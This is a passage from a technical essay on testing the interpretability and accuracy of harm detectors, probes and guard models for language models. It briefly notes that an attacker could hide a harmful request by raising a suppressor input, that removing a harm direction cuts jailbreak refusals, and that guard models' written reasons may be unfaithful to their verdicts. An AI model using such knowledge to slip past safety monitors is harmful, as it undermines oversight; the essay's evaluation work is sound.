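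$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

In the four requests above, this is 0.25 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, so the suppressor gets no importance. But shuffling one input at a time, as Breiman did with the hepatitis data, can assign importance to a suppressor, because the detector makes more errors without it.

The covariance shows how an input varies with the detector's score, while the weight shows how the score would change if only that input changed. An attacker who found a way to raise *x*₂ alone could hide a harmful request, and a developer who looked only at the covariance of zero would miss this danger.

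Duplicated inputs make weights arbitrary in another way, since the weight can be divided between them in any proportion without changing the scores. The split depends on the penalty that developers add to keep weights small. A penalty on squared weights favours an even split. If the weights sum to 1, for example, the even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting all the weight on one input gives 1² + 0² = 1. A penalty on absolute values, which drives some weights to zero, is the same for every split into non-negative weights, so chance or the details of the software may determine which input keeps its weight. A zero weight on a feature named "weapons" therefore doesn't show that the detector ignores weapons, because a duplicate of that feature may carry the weight.

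Sparse autoencoders can produce near-duplicates of this kind. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which several features share one concept, and absorption, in which a specialised feature also represents a more general property. For example, a general weapons feature might not activate on requests about bombs because an explosives feature already represents the weapons property. The scale of a feature is also arbitrary unless training fixes it. Halving a feature's activations and doubling its weight leaves every score unchanged, so comparing raw weights across features can mislead.

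Weights also depend on which other inputs the developer includes, so someone interpreting a weight has to consider those inputs too. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

### Testing a feature's name

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for each kind of claim separately. Three of these claims matter most for detectors.

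| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected examples that activate it | The description predicts activation on unseen positive and negative cases | It also survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts the label | A correlation in the training data | Good performance on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision for the rivals, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
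| The model uses the feature | The feature is active alongside the behaviour | A targeted change to it has the predicted effect | Inputs that change only the meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative pathways |

The measures of predictive performance discussed earlier all belong in the middle row, and no amount of evidence in that row establishes the claims in the other two.

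Researchers write a description of a feature using one set of cases, then test it, unchanged, on new ones. The new cases include hard negatives, which resemble the positives but lack the described property. Someone who sees only the description predicts whether the feature will be active on each new case. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

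Hard negatives matter because random ones are too easy. Suppose researchers have named a feature "asks how to build a bomb", but it responds to the word "bomb". It is active on 95 of 100 requests for bomb-making instructions, on one of 100 random harmless requests, and on 90 of 100 harmless requests about bath bombs, war films and the news. The name fits 95 of 96 activations when the test uses the random negatives, but only 95 of 185 when it uses the hard ones.

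The right test for a feature depends on its name. A feature named "intent to hurt someone" should still respond when someone paraphrases the sentence, but a feature named after a word need not. Researchers have tested whether features that seemed to represent a model's reasoning responded to reasoning or to the phrases that usually accompany it. They inserted cue phrases into text and rewrote passages without changing their meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss such features in a survey and conclude that activation patterns alone cannot establish that a feature represents abstract reasoning.

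A description can also pass because it is vague. "Related to danger" might correctly predict when a feature is active but describe fifty other features equally well. Researchers can check for this by asking people to pick the feature that matches the description from several with similar activations.

### Controls for what a probe would find anyway

A probe can succeed because its training procedure is good at finding patterns, even if the language model doesn't represent the concept. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this problem. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Since the labels had nothing to do with grammar, the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the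 control task.

A developer could adapt the idea to a harm probe by giving each topic, such as explosives, baking or tax, a random label, training the probe on those labels and testing it on new requests about the same topics. If the probe classified 95% of requests correctly with the real labels and 90% with the random ones, the 95% would be weak evidence that it detected harmfulness, because it could have done almost as well by recognising topics.

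Mohammad and Bayazıt ran a related check by replacing their harm directions with random ones. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here averaged over harmful and harmless prompts and multiplied by 100. The average F1 fell from 86.3 to 77.2 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.3 to 79.9 on OLMo2-7B. They take this to confirm that the choice of direction matters, which is fair. But guessing would score about 50 on a balanced test set, so much of the detector's success does not seem to depend on meaningful directions. The detector's last stage could evidently learn to use almost any projection of the activations.

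Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders by randomising parts of the autoencoder or the language model it is applied to. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings, features from randomised language models got average interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high average score can therefore reflect structure that was present before the model was trained.

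### Changing the feature inside the model

The claim that a model uses a feature calls for an intervention. Researchers change the feature, let the model continue its computation and see whether its behaviour changes as the name predicts. With a sparse autoencoder, the obvious method is to change the feature list **h** to **h**′ and replace the activations **x** with the version rebuilt from **h**′. But the rebuilt version is never perfect, so this also introduces the reconstruction error, which may do more damage than the intended change. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this:

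$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{D}(\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})$$

The matrix **D** holds the weights that rebuild **x** from **h**. Only the difference between the two feature lists enters the model, so **x**′ equals **x** when the lists are the same. The edited **x**′ can still be a combination of activations that never occurs naturally.

With a linear probe, researchers can remove its direction from the activations. If **v** is the direction scaled to length 1, then

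$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested their harm direction this way, using 200 jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) that the models would normally refuse. Removing the direction at the middle layer where the harm score rose fastest cut Llama's refusals from 94.5% to 61.0% and OLMo2's from 93.0% to 58.5%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 left refusals between 86.5% and 90.5%. They conclude that the direction causally influences safety behaviour.

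The comparison across layers supports them, but they did not report a control with other directions at the middle layer. A random direction would be a poor control because removing it would usually change the activations very little. A fair control would have to change them by as much as removing the original direction does. The result also doesn't establish that the direction means "harm", since removing a direction that meant "I should refuse" would produce the same drop. Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses could distinguish the two meanings. The direction should be active on the first group if it means "harm" and on the second if it means "I should refuse".

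An intervention can also work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has three activations and outputs the sum of the last two. On input A the activations are (2, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On input B they are (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. The first activation differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the third alone accounts for the difference in output.

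Suppose a researcher finds that the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 distinguishes A from B, and copies A's value along it into B. B's activations become (1, 1, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The intervention succeeds even though the third activation, which normally produces the difference, is still zero. Copying along this direction transferred a signal from the activation that the model ignores to the one that is normally inactive.

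Copying each activation separately exposes the problem. Copying only A's first or only its second activation into B leaves the output at 0, but copying only the third changes it to 1. The example is constructed and doesn't show how often real probes mislead in this way. The opposite mistake can occur when a model has two pathways that can each produce a refusal. Removing a feature from one pathway may change nothing, even though the model normally uses that feature.

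### Stability across training runs

Researchers often argue that a direction is real because training finds it again on different data. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted their harm directions on five random 80% subsets of the training data and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was above 0.97 at every layer they reported, on all four language models. They take this to show that the directions reflect real structure rather than sampling noise.

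The selections overlap, however. Two random selections of 80% have on average 80% of their cases in common, which makes the directions more alike than they would be on separate data. The effect is easy to estimate for a simpler method that takes the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activations. If *S* is the squared length of the true difference and *N* that of the sampling noise, then

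$$\text{similarity} \approx \frac{S + 0.8N}{S + N}$$

A similarity of 0.97 implies *S* is about 5.7 times *N*. With no overlap, the similarity would be *S*/(*S* + *N*), or about 0.85. This is only a rough guide, because Mohammad and Bayazıt use a more elaborate method. But two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the harm directions are probably fairly stable.

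Finding the same directions in every random sample of the training data doesn't tell us what they mean. If the harmful prompts in the data tend to be longer, or to use role-play, the same will be true in each sample, and training will find the same misleading direction each time. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that their directions may partly encode accidental features of style or demography in the training data. Jayabahu's probes have the same problem, because conversations with allies fit both "the truth" and "the required answer" in every sample.

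The harm detector may rely on a shortcut to detect jailbreaks. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that it does well on them because their harmful intent emerges gradually. Yet on Llama, the harm score for jailbreaks first passed the threshold at layer 7 on average, compared with layer 14 for direct harmful requests. The researchers also say that early layers mostly represent surface form, so the early signal might come from the peculiar wording of jailbreaks. Testing the detector on harmless requests in the same style would help to show whether it does.

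Instability is more informative than stability, because very different weights that predict equally well are another case of the Rashomon effect. Researchers should test stability, but a direction that passes still needs further tests of whether its name is accurate.

### Reasons in words

Anyone can read a guard model's written reasons, but a plausible reason may not be faithful, that is, it may not be what actually produced the verdict. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) distinguishes tests of whether explanations are useful to people from tests of whether they accurately reflect the model. Asking people to rate how convincing a reason sounds is only a test of the first kind.

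Lipton describes a system in which one model played a game and another explained its strategy. The researchers had trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so it could sound right without describing what the first model did. He compares this to college admissions, where officials' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who train a guard model to write reasons that reviewers approve of run the same risk, because reviewers may approve a reason for sounding plausible.

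A faithful reason should let a reader correctly predict the detector's output in other cases. If a guard model's stated reason for flagging a request is that the user asked for quantities, deleting the quantities should change the verdict or at least lower the score, and should have more effect than deleting other text of similar length. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a version of this test called counterfactual simulation, in which a person reads the explanation and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

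Developers can also test a model that works from a written policy by editing the policy. Suppose gpt-oss-safeguard flags a chemistry question and cites the third clause. The developer can delete that clause and run the model again. If the verdict stays the same, another clause may cover the question, or the model may be relying on what it learned in training and citing the clause as a justification. Deleting the other relevant clauses as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

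A developer also has to look for influences that the written reasons leave out, for example by rewriting the same requests in a different dialect or replacing a harmless name with one from another country. If the verdicts changed but the reasons never mentioned dialect or nationality, the reasons would be unfaithful, however sensible each one looked. Such gaps are possible, since the activations of Jiao and Anderson's guard models distinguished safe from unsafe transcripts that the models' verdicts did not.

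When the model writes its reasoning before the verdict, the developer can also edit the reasoning. Replacing "the user wants to harm someone" with "the user is writing a safety manual" should often change the verdict. If the verdict hardly ever changes, the model probably reached it without relying on the written reasoning.

None of these tests is conclusive for a single case. If a request contains two sufficient grounds for a flag, removing one changes nothing, even if the model relied on it. Edited text can also be unnatural, and Lee and colleagues warn that perturbing inputs this way can give unfaithful results. They also described language models' explanations of their own behaviour as underexplored in 2025. A developer who wants to rely on a guard model's written reasons should therefore test that model rather than assume its reasons are faithful.

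### Setting a pass mark

People often call a detector interpretable because it is a linear model, a decision tree or a set of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such shortcuts most appropriate once researchers have validated them, for instance in experiments with people. For example, a smaller tree is more interpretable if someone has shown that people understand smaller trees better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* sensibly limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but a depth limit doesn't measure what people can do with the tree.

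Lipton advises choosing a definition and then showing that the model meets it. For a detector, that means stating a claim, a test and a pass mark before looking at the results. The pass marks in this table are invented.

| Claim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer can work the rule by hand | Reviewers apply it to 100 new requests, with two minutes for each | They match the detector on at least 95 |
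| This feature means "asks for quantities" | Readers who see only the name predict when the feature is active; half of the cases are hard negatives | They are right on at least 90%, and do clearly worse with the name of a similar feature |
| The monitored model uses this direction to decide whether to refuse | Researchers remove the direction, then make 20 other changes of the same size | Refusals fall more than with any of the 20 |
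| The written reasons are faithful | The developer deletes the detail that each reason names, then an unrelated one | The verdict changes in at least 80% of cases, against at most 10% for unrelated details |

A detector can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The point score passes the first, but its points may not correspond to anything in the monitored model. A direction could pass the third even if nobody has named it correctly.

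Like tests of prediction, these tests need enough cases. If a test of a name finds no errors on 60 hard negatives, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is still about 5%. A pass also applies only to cases like those in the test. Mohammad and Bayazıt's training data is mostly in English, and they advise operators who work in other languages to validate the harm directions again. A name that fits a feature in short English requests may not fit it in a long conversation in Turkish, so a developer has to recheck a parameter's meaning, as well as the detector's error rate, when the traffic changes.

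## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Tests like those in the previous section rule out many detectors. If the detectors that pass make more mistakes than the ones that fail, a developer who insists on interpretability will miss more harm or block more harmless users. Breiman believed that the most accurate methods are usually hard to understand, and many engineers still take this for granted. Rudin thinks it is false for a large class of problems. For detectors, the answer seems to depend on what the detector takes as input and how one defines "interpretable".

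### The claim and a weaker one

The trade-off claim compares two sets of detectors. Suppose *F* contains every detector that a developer could build for a task, and *I* contains those that pass a chosen test of interpretability. *L*(*d*) is the error that detector *d* would make on new cases, with misses and false alarms weighted as the developer thinks right. Then

$$\text{cost of interpretability} = \min_{d\in I} L(d) - \min_{d\in F} L(d)$$

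Every detector in *I* is also in *F*, so requiring interpretability can't raise the best achievable accuracy. The trade-off claim is that it lowers accuracy enough to matter. The size of the loss depends on the test for interpretability. If any detector that writes a readable reason passes, *I* contains some very powerful language models and the loss is probably tiny. If a person has to be able to work out the score by hand, *I* is much smaller and the loss may be larger.

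A weaker claim is that interpretable detectors take more work to build, for instance more labelling, more expert time or a longer search. This could be true even if the cost in accuracy were zero. The two claims are easy to confuse because nobody observes the best possible detector of either kind. An experiment compares the best ones that somebody found:

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{cost} + s_I - s_F$$

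Here *s*<sub>I</sub> and *s*<sub>F</sub> are the amounts by which the two detectors fall short of the best in their sets. Suppose the true loss of accuracy from interpretability is 1 percentage point, the interpretable detector falls short by 0.5 points and the other one by 2. The measured gap is then −0.5 points, so the interpretable detector scores higher. Shmueli's formula gives one reason why a flexible model might fall further short, since its estimates vary more from sample to sample when there is little data. An experiment therefore can't settle whether the true loss is zero, but a developer can learn from it what to expect with a given amount of data and effort, which is usually more useful.

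### Rudin's argument

Rudin has argued since 2019 that accuracy and simplicity do not generally conflict. Her explanation relies on work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr about the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest. Suppose this set is large enough to contain a ball of functions, meaning a good model and every function close to it. If the good model is a polynomial of high degree, the ball probably also contains a smoother polynomial of lower degree, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. That simpler polynomial is in the Rashomon set, so it predicts nearly as well as the best model. If the set is large enough to contain several separate balls, it contains several simple models.

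Noise in the outcomes makes such large sets more likely. In Shmueli's formula for squared error, noise adds the same variance σ² to every model's error. Suppose a simple model is typically wrong about the true average response by 0.1, which adds 0.01 when squared. If σ² is 1, the error rises from 1 to 1.01, and few tests would detect the difference. If σ² is 0.001, the error rises elevenfold, from 0.001 to 0.011. Rudin adds that noise makes complicated models generalise worse, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those are about equally good.

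She learned this from a project in New York City that began in 2007. Her team had to predict fires and explosions in manholes from electrical records, some of which dated from the 1880s, and from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

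By this argument, simple, accurate models are likely but not guaranteed. A Rashomon set could be large and still contain only complicated models, if no simple function closely approximated any of them. Rudin also defines simplicity broadly, to cover anything that fits on an index card, including models that add up a separate curve for each variable. In such a model, the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, which a straight line does not allow.

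### Why text and activations are different

Most of the evidence for this view comes from tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as a student's absences or a patient's blood pressure. Rudin's argument is that a simple function of the available inputs can predict well. When the inputs are activations, a linear probe is already a simple function, and it often predicts well, but it is a sum of 2,560 or more unnamed terms. A shorter formula made of unnamed terms would be easier to work out by hand but no easier to understand. To get named parameters, a developer needs different inputs, and Rudin's argument doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by using them.

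The premise about noise holds only in part. Rudin exempts language processing because she thinks the input nearly determines the label there, but harmfulness is often less clear-cut. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students label 1,275 prompts from a publicly available safety data set as safe or harmful. Where several students labelled the same prompt, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students' labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts.

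These prompts were unusually hard, because the researchers picked ones that existing classifiers were unsure about. No detector can match the labels very often on disputed requests, so a simple detector might do about as well as a complicated one. In ordinary traffic, most requests are clearly harmless and a few are clearly harmful, and a larger model may well recognise disguised requests that a simple one misses.

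### Students and houses

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and understanding on two public datasets. One contains 1,044 records of Portuguese students and is used to predict who will fail the final year. The other contains 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and is used to predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision among the 25% of cases with the highest scores.

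| Model | Kind | Students, accuracy | Students, precision in top quarter | Houses, accuracy | Houses, precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Black box | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | Black box | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | Interpretable | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | Interpretable | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

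XGBoost adds up many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It classified less than one percentage point more cases correctly than the best interpretable model on both tables. Its precision was the same on the student table but 7 percentage points higher on the housing table. Out of 400 inspections, XGBoost would send assessors to 340 houses above the price limit and the decision tree to 312. The overall share of correct answers did not show this difference among the top-ranked cases, which are the ones that matter to anyone who can review only a few.

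To measure understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, with a list of each model's most important features. They tried to predict the model's output for a new student or house, and then name its most important feature. The study found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models more confusing. People shown a decision tree often named the feature at the top of the diagram, whether or not it was the most important.

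The result is a good reason not to call a model interpretable because of its type. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are just as easy to understand, because each group supplied about 160 answers per task and the study could have missed a difference of up to roughly 11 points. Bell and colleagues also conclude that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. But the study tested whether people understood the random forest, not XGBoost. On both tables, the random forest's precision in the top quarter was no higher than that of the best interpretable model participants saw.

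The study also doesn't measure the accuracy lost by removing predictive inputs that people can't interpret. Postcodes had been the most important features in the housing models, but the researchers removed them from every model, partly because participants wouldn't know the areas and partly because postcodes are closely linked to race. People can't interpret any of the inputs to a detector that uses activations, so most of the accuracy lost to interpretability there would come from giving up such inputs.

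### Replacing activations with named features

A sparse autoencoder is the usual way to turn a model's activations into features that can be named, somewhat like the columns of a table. The autoencoder computes these features from the activations, so they can't contain more information than the activations do. The best possible detector that uses features therefore can't be better than the best one that uses activations. Features could still help in practice if a few of them match the concept of harm, because a probe might then learn the concept from fewer examples and rely less on coincidental patterns in the training data.

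Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported some early signs of this in 2024 in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they asked readers to treat like preliminary results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using either autoencoder features or raw activations from the middle layer. They did this for a small model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose autoencoder had a million features. The training prompts were synthetic.

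The feature probes roughly matched or slightly outperformed the probes on raw activations on synthetic test prompts, and did slightly worse on prompts written by people. Their clearest success was on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, where they had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probes. Decision trees, which are easier to read, did worse than either kind of probe. One simplified tree used only three features, which responded to dangerous pathogens, ways of spreading something through the air, and ways of keeping a pathogen alive.

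Bricken and colleagues also found a feature that responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. The probe used this feature as a shortcut, giving it a large negative weight because such instructions mostly came with harmless requests in the synthetic data. When they removed the feature and retrained the probe, it did worse on several synthetic test sets but no worse on prompts written by people. Some of the accuracy that a developer gives up for interpretability may therefore never have carried over to real traffic.

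To get these gains, the researchers had to give the autoencoder extra biology text, mark speakers' turns consistently across three data sets, and take each feature's highest value over the prompt. Where features did worse, they could close the gap by adding the residual, the part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce. The residual isn't made up of named features, so a probe that uses it is less interpretable. Surprisingly, a probe on the residual alone did about as well as the other probes.

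Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much larger test. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an address is in Manhattan, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B. To build each feature probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression, XGBoost and small neural networks.

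Their main test imitates a developer who tries every available method on validation data, keeps the best one and then measures its performance on test data. The researchers ran this test with and without feature probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, the developer would have chosen a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including feature probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding options can lower the score because the method that does best on validation data isn't always the best on new data.

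Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help most in difficult conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%. Neither change gave the feature probes an advantage. To test label noise and distribution shift, they compared a feature probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations, because validation data is unreliable in those cases. The feature probe did no better when they flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight tasks with altered test cases, such as prompts in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, it often did worse.

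The slight fall in the main test understates how much accuracy a developer would lose if feature probes were required, because a developer who is merely allowed to use them can ignore them whenever they do badly. The direct comparisons are closer to testing a strict requirement, and in those the feature probes did worse than logistic regression in every condition, averaged across tasks. They did better with 128 features than with 16, so greater accuracy meant more feature names for a person to check.

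The researchers then looked for the reason on three of the shifted tasks. A language model described the top eight features, and another ranked them by how relevant they seemed to the task. For detecting the phrase "living room", the lowest-ranked feature responded to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the shifted cases by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. The third task seemed to need all eight features. Feature descriptions can therefore help a developer repair a detector, though here the interpretable detectors were the ones that needed repair.

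Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task closer to that of a harm classifier. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that feature probes underperformed linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. The team had hoped features would help with this kind of shift, and it gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority partly because of this result.

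### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers had reported that feature classifiers beat raw activations on Gemma models. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the positive results compare features with activations from the last token only. A classifier that uses features from the whole prompt has more information, because a dangerous sentence in the middle may leave little trace at the last token. When Kantamneni's group let the raw probe weigh all the tokens too, much of the features' apparent advantage disappeared.

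Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think this explains the whole disagreement, because both groups tried several ways of combining tokens. To find the cause, someone would have to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier in both comparisons. But the choice of baseline clearly matters. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team, who had hoped the features would do better, describe being misled several times by promising improvements that vanished once they built a stronger baseline. Efron had similarly warned Breiman that new methods look good when researchers put less effort into the old ones.

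The loss may also come from faults in current autoencoders rather than from naming itself. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies ten language models in which a few activations are enormous. These activations cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers to lie along a single direction, so an autoencoder can score very well by reproducing that direction and little else. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. If some of that unexplained variance carries information about harm, a feature probe can't use it.

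The same fault makes the features unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, and found that 47 of the top 50 had no match when they trained the autoencoder again. Many different sets of features can reproduce the dominant direction equally well, so each training run produces a different set. Adding a small penalty on large feature values raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. This resembles the situation in Rudin's argument, where many solutions are nearly equal in quality and a more orderly one is available with almost no loss of quality.

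But a feature that recurs may still have the wrong name, and better reconstruction doesn't ensure better detection. Delisle and Tan cite work in which a preprocessing step worsened reconstruction but improved sparse probes. The negative results are therefore good evidence about the autoencoders that researchers tested in 2025, but weaker evidence that named features must always reduce accuracy.

### Making a classifier state the user's intent

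In one recent case, a more readable detector was clearly more accurate. Ferrao and colleagues asked their student annotators for a label and one sentence about what each user was trying to achieve. They then fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one to output only "safe" or "harmful" and the other to write the intent first and then the label. On two validation sets, the F1 for harmful prompts was 0.668 for the first version and 0.750 for the second.

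The improvement probably comes from extra information in the training data. A label marks a role-play about a poison-maker as safe, and the written intent adds the reason. Another of the group's experiments separates the effect of better labels from that of the intents. A student model trained on explanations from a larger model had an average F1 of 0.800 with the data set's original labels, 0.811 with the new human labels and 0.822 with the human intents as well, so about half of the gain came from better labels.

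The group's best classifier learned by trial and error. One version earned a reward for a correct label. In the other, the reward also depended on how well the stated intent matched the human one. Average F1 on five public benchmarks was 0.818 (95% interval 0.807 to 0.830) when only the label was rewarded and 0.836 (0.824 to 0.847) when the intent counted too. The best dedicated guard model in the comparison scored 0.809, and the general model GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. Both versions of the classifier had to write out an intent, so the difference of 0.018 between them measures the effect of also rewarding a matching intent, though their intervals overlap a little.

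Other ways of using the intents were less reliable. The researchers also trained models to prefer the human intents to mistaken ones. This raised the average F1 from 0.792 to 0.812 when they selected the best of ten runs on validation data, but only to 0.795 when they averaged over all ten runs.

This classifier is interpretable only in that it gives a reason in words. Ferrao and colleagues call an intent faithful if it agrees with the human description of what the user wanted. Such agreement doesn't show that the stated intent produced the verdict, and some of their cases suggest that it doesn't always. In six cases, an earlier version and the best version wrote very similar intents for a harmless prompt, but only the earlier one called the prompt harmful. The researchers think that alarming words in the prompt had overridden an intent that the model stated correctly.

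Their method includes the first steps of a test like the edited reasoning described earlier. They sampled several intents for the same prompt, held each one fixed and asked the model for a label. They used this procedure to collect mistakes for training, not to measure how often the label followed the intent.

The accuracy also took time and labour. The best classifier took 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 5 for the simplest intent-writing one. The students wrote 1,724 usable annotations at a median of 57 seconds each, or about 27 hours of work. This fits the weaker claim that interpretable detectors take more effort much better than the claim that interpretability trades off against accuracy.

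### A detector with seven inputs

Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, which condenses a prompt's path through a language model into seven numbers, also did well for its size. The table gives its average F1 over eight benchmarks, multiplied by 100, for each language model whose activations it uses. It is compared with four separate guard models and two simpler detectors that use the same activations.

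| Activations from | Seven-number detector | Better of the two simpler detectors | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 81.7 | 87.8 |
| OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.8 |

Averaged across benchmarks, the small detector beat the best guard model on one set of activations and lost by 1.5 to 3.1 points on the other three. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. With OLMo2, the detector led on jailbreaks by 98.4 to 96.9, but trailed the best guard by 4.3 points on real conversations from ToxicChat and by 8.4 points on OpenAI's moderation data. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that it beat every guard on jailbreaks whichever language model's activations it used, but their results show this only for OLMo2. They also identify the guard models only as A to D, so nobody can check how strong those models were.

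Replacing the small network in the detector's last step with the eight-parameter logistic regression, which can be worked out by hand, lowered the average F1 by 0.9 to 1.0 points. Using only one of the seven numbers, the final harm score, lowered it by 1.5 to 1.9 points. But the seven numbers only describe the shape of a curve, such as how steadily the harm score rises from layer to layer. They don't identify what in the prompt made it rise, which depends on the much larger set of weights that produce the curve.

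### The size of the cost

The results differ by input and by what the developer wants to understand.

| What the detector reads | What a person can understand | Measured difference from a less interpretable rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tables with named columns | The whole model | Less than 1 point of accuracy lost; 0 or 7 points of precision lost in the top quarter |
| Activations rewritten as features | The name of each input | Usually a loss; a gain of 0.06 in AUROC on translated and encoded prompts in one preliminary study |
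| Seven numbers computed from activations | The last step of the calculation | About 1 point of F1 lost |
| Text | A stated intent | A gain of about 8 points of F1 over labels alone on validation data |

For ordinary tables, Rudin is mostly right, though a small overall difference in accuracy can hide a larger one among the highest scores. For activations, detectors with named inputs have usually been somewhat less accurate than a well-built linear probe. The loss looks modest in most of these tests, but it tends to appear under distribution shift, when a developer most needs accuracy. For text, asking for a stated intent seems to require more computing time and labelling without reducing accuracy.

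These figures don't cover the most demanding sense of interpretability, in which a parameter reflects something that helps determine the monitored model's behaviour. None of the detectors had to meet that standard, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The evidence also comes from harmful requests and everyday classification tasks. A shortage of reliable labels prevents the same comparison for misalignment classifiers.

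## Arguments for and against requiring interpretability

Interpretability seems to make many detectors slightly less accurate, so developers have to decide whether it is worth the lost accuracy. A developer who requires it will turn down a detector that nobody understands, even if it makes the fewest errors. This is justified only if understanding a detector gives the developer something that more testing couldn't. Much of the debate comes from medicine, where doctors face the same choice with programs that diagnose diseases or predict deaths.

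### Shortcuts that test sets miss

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate method was a neural network, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

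The rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

The researchers inferred that the neural network had also learned this pattern, though nobody had seen it there. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

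The case suggests an argument for requiring interpretability:

1. A detector can rely on a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the label in the available data but is not the harm itself.
2. If the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, the shortcut works on them too, and the test does not reveal it.
3. Someone who can read the detector's parameters can find the shortcut.
4. Therefore, developers should use only detectors whose parameters people can read.

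A shortcut can even improve a model's score on a test set. Correcting the asthma weight would probably have raised the measured error, because the asthma patients in the test data died less often.

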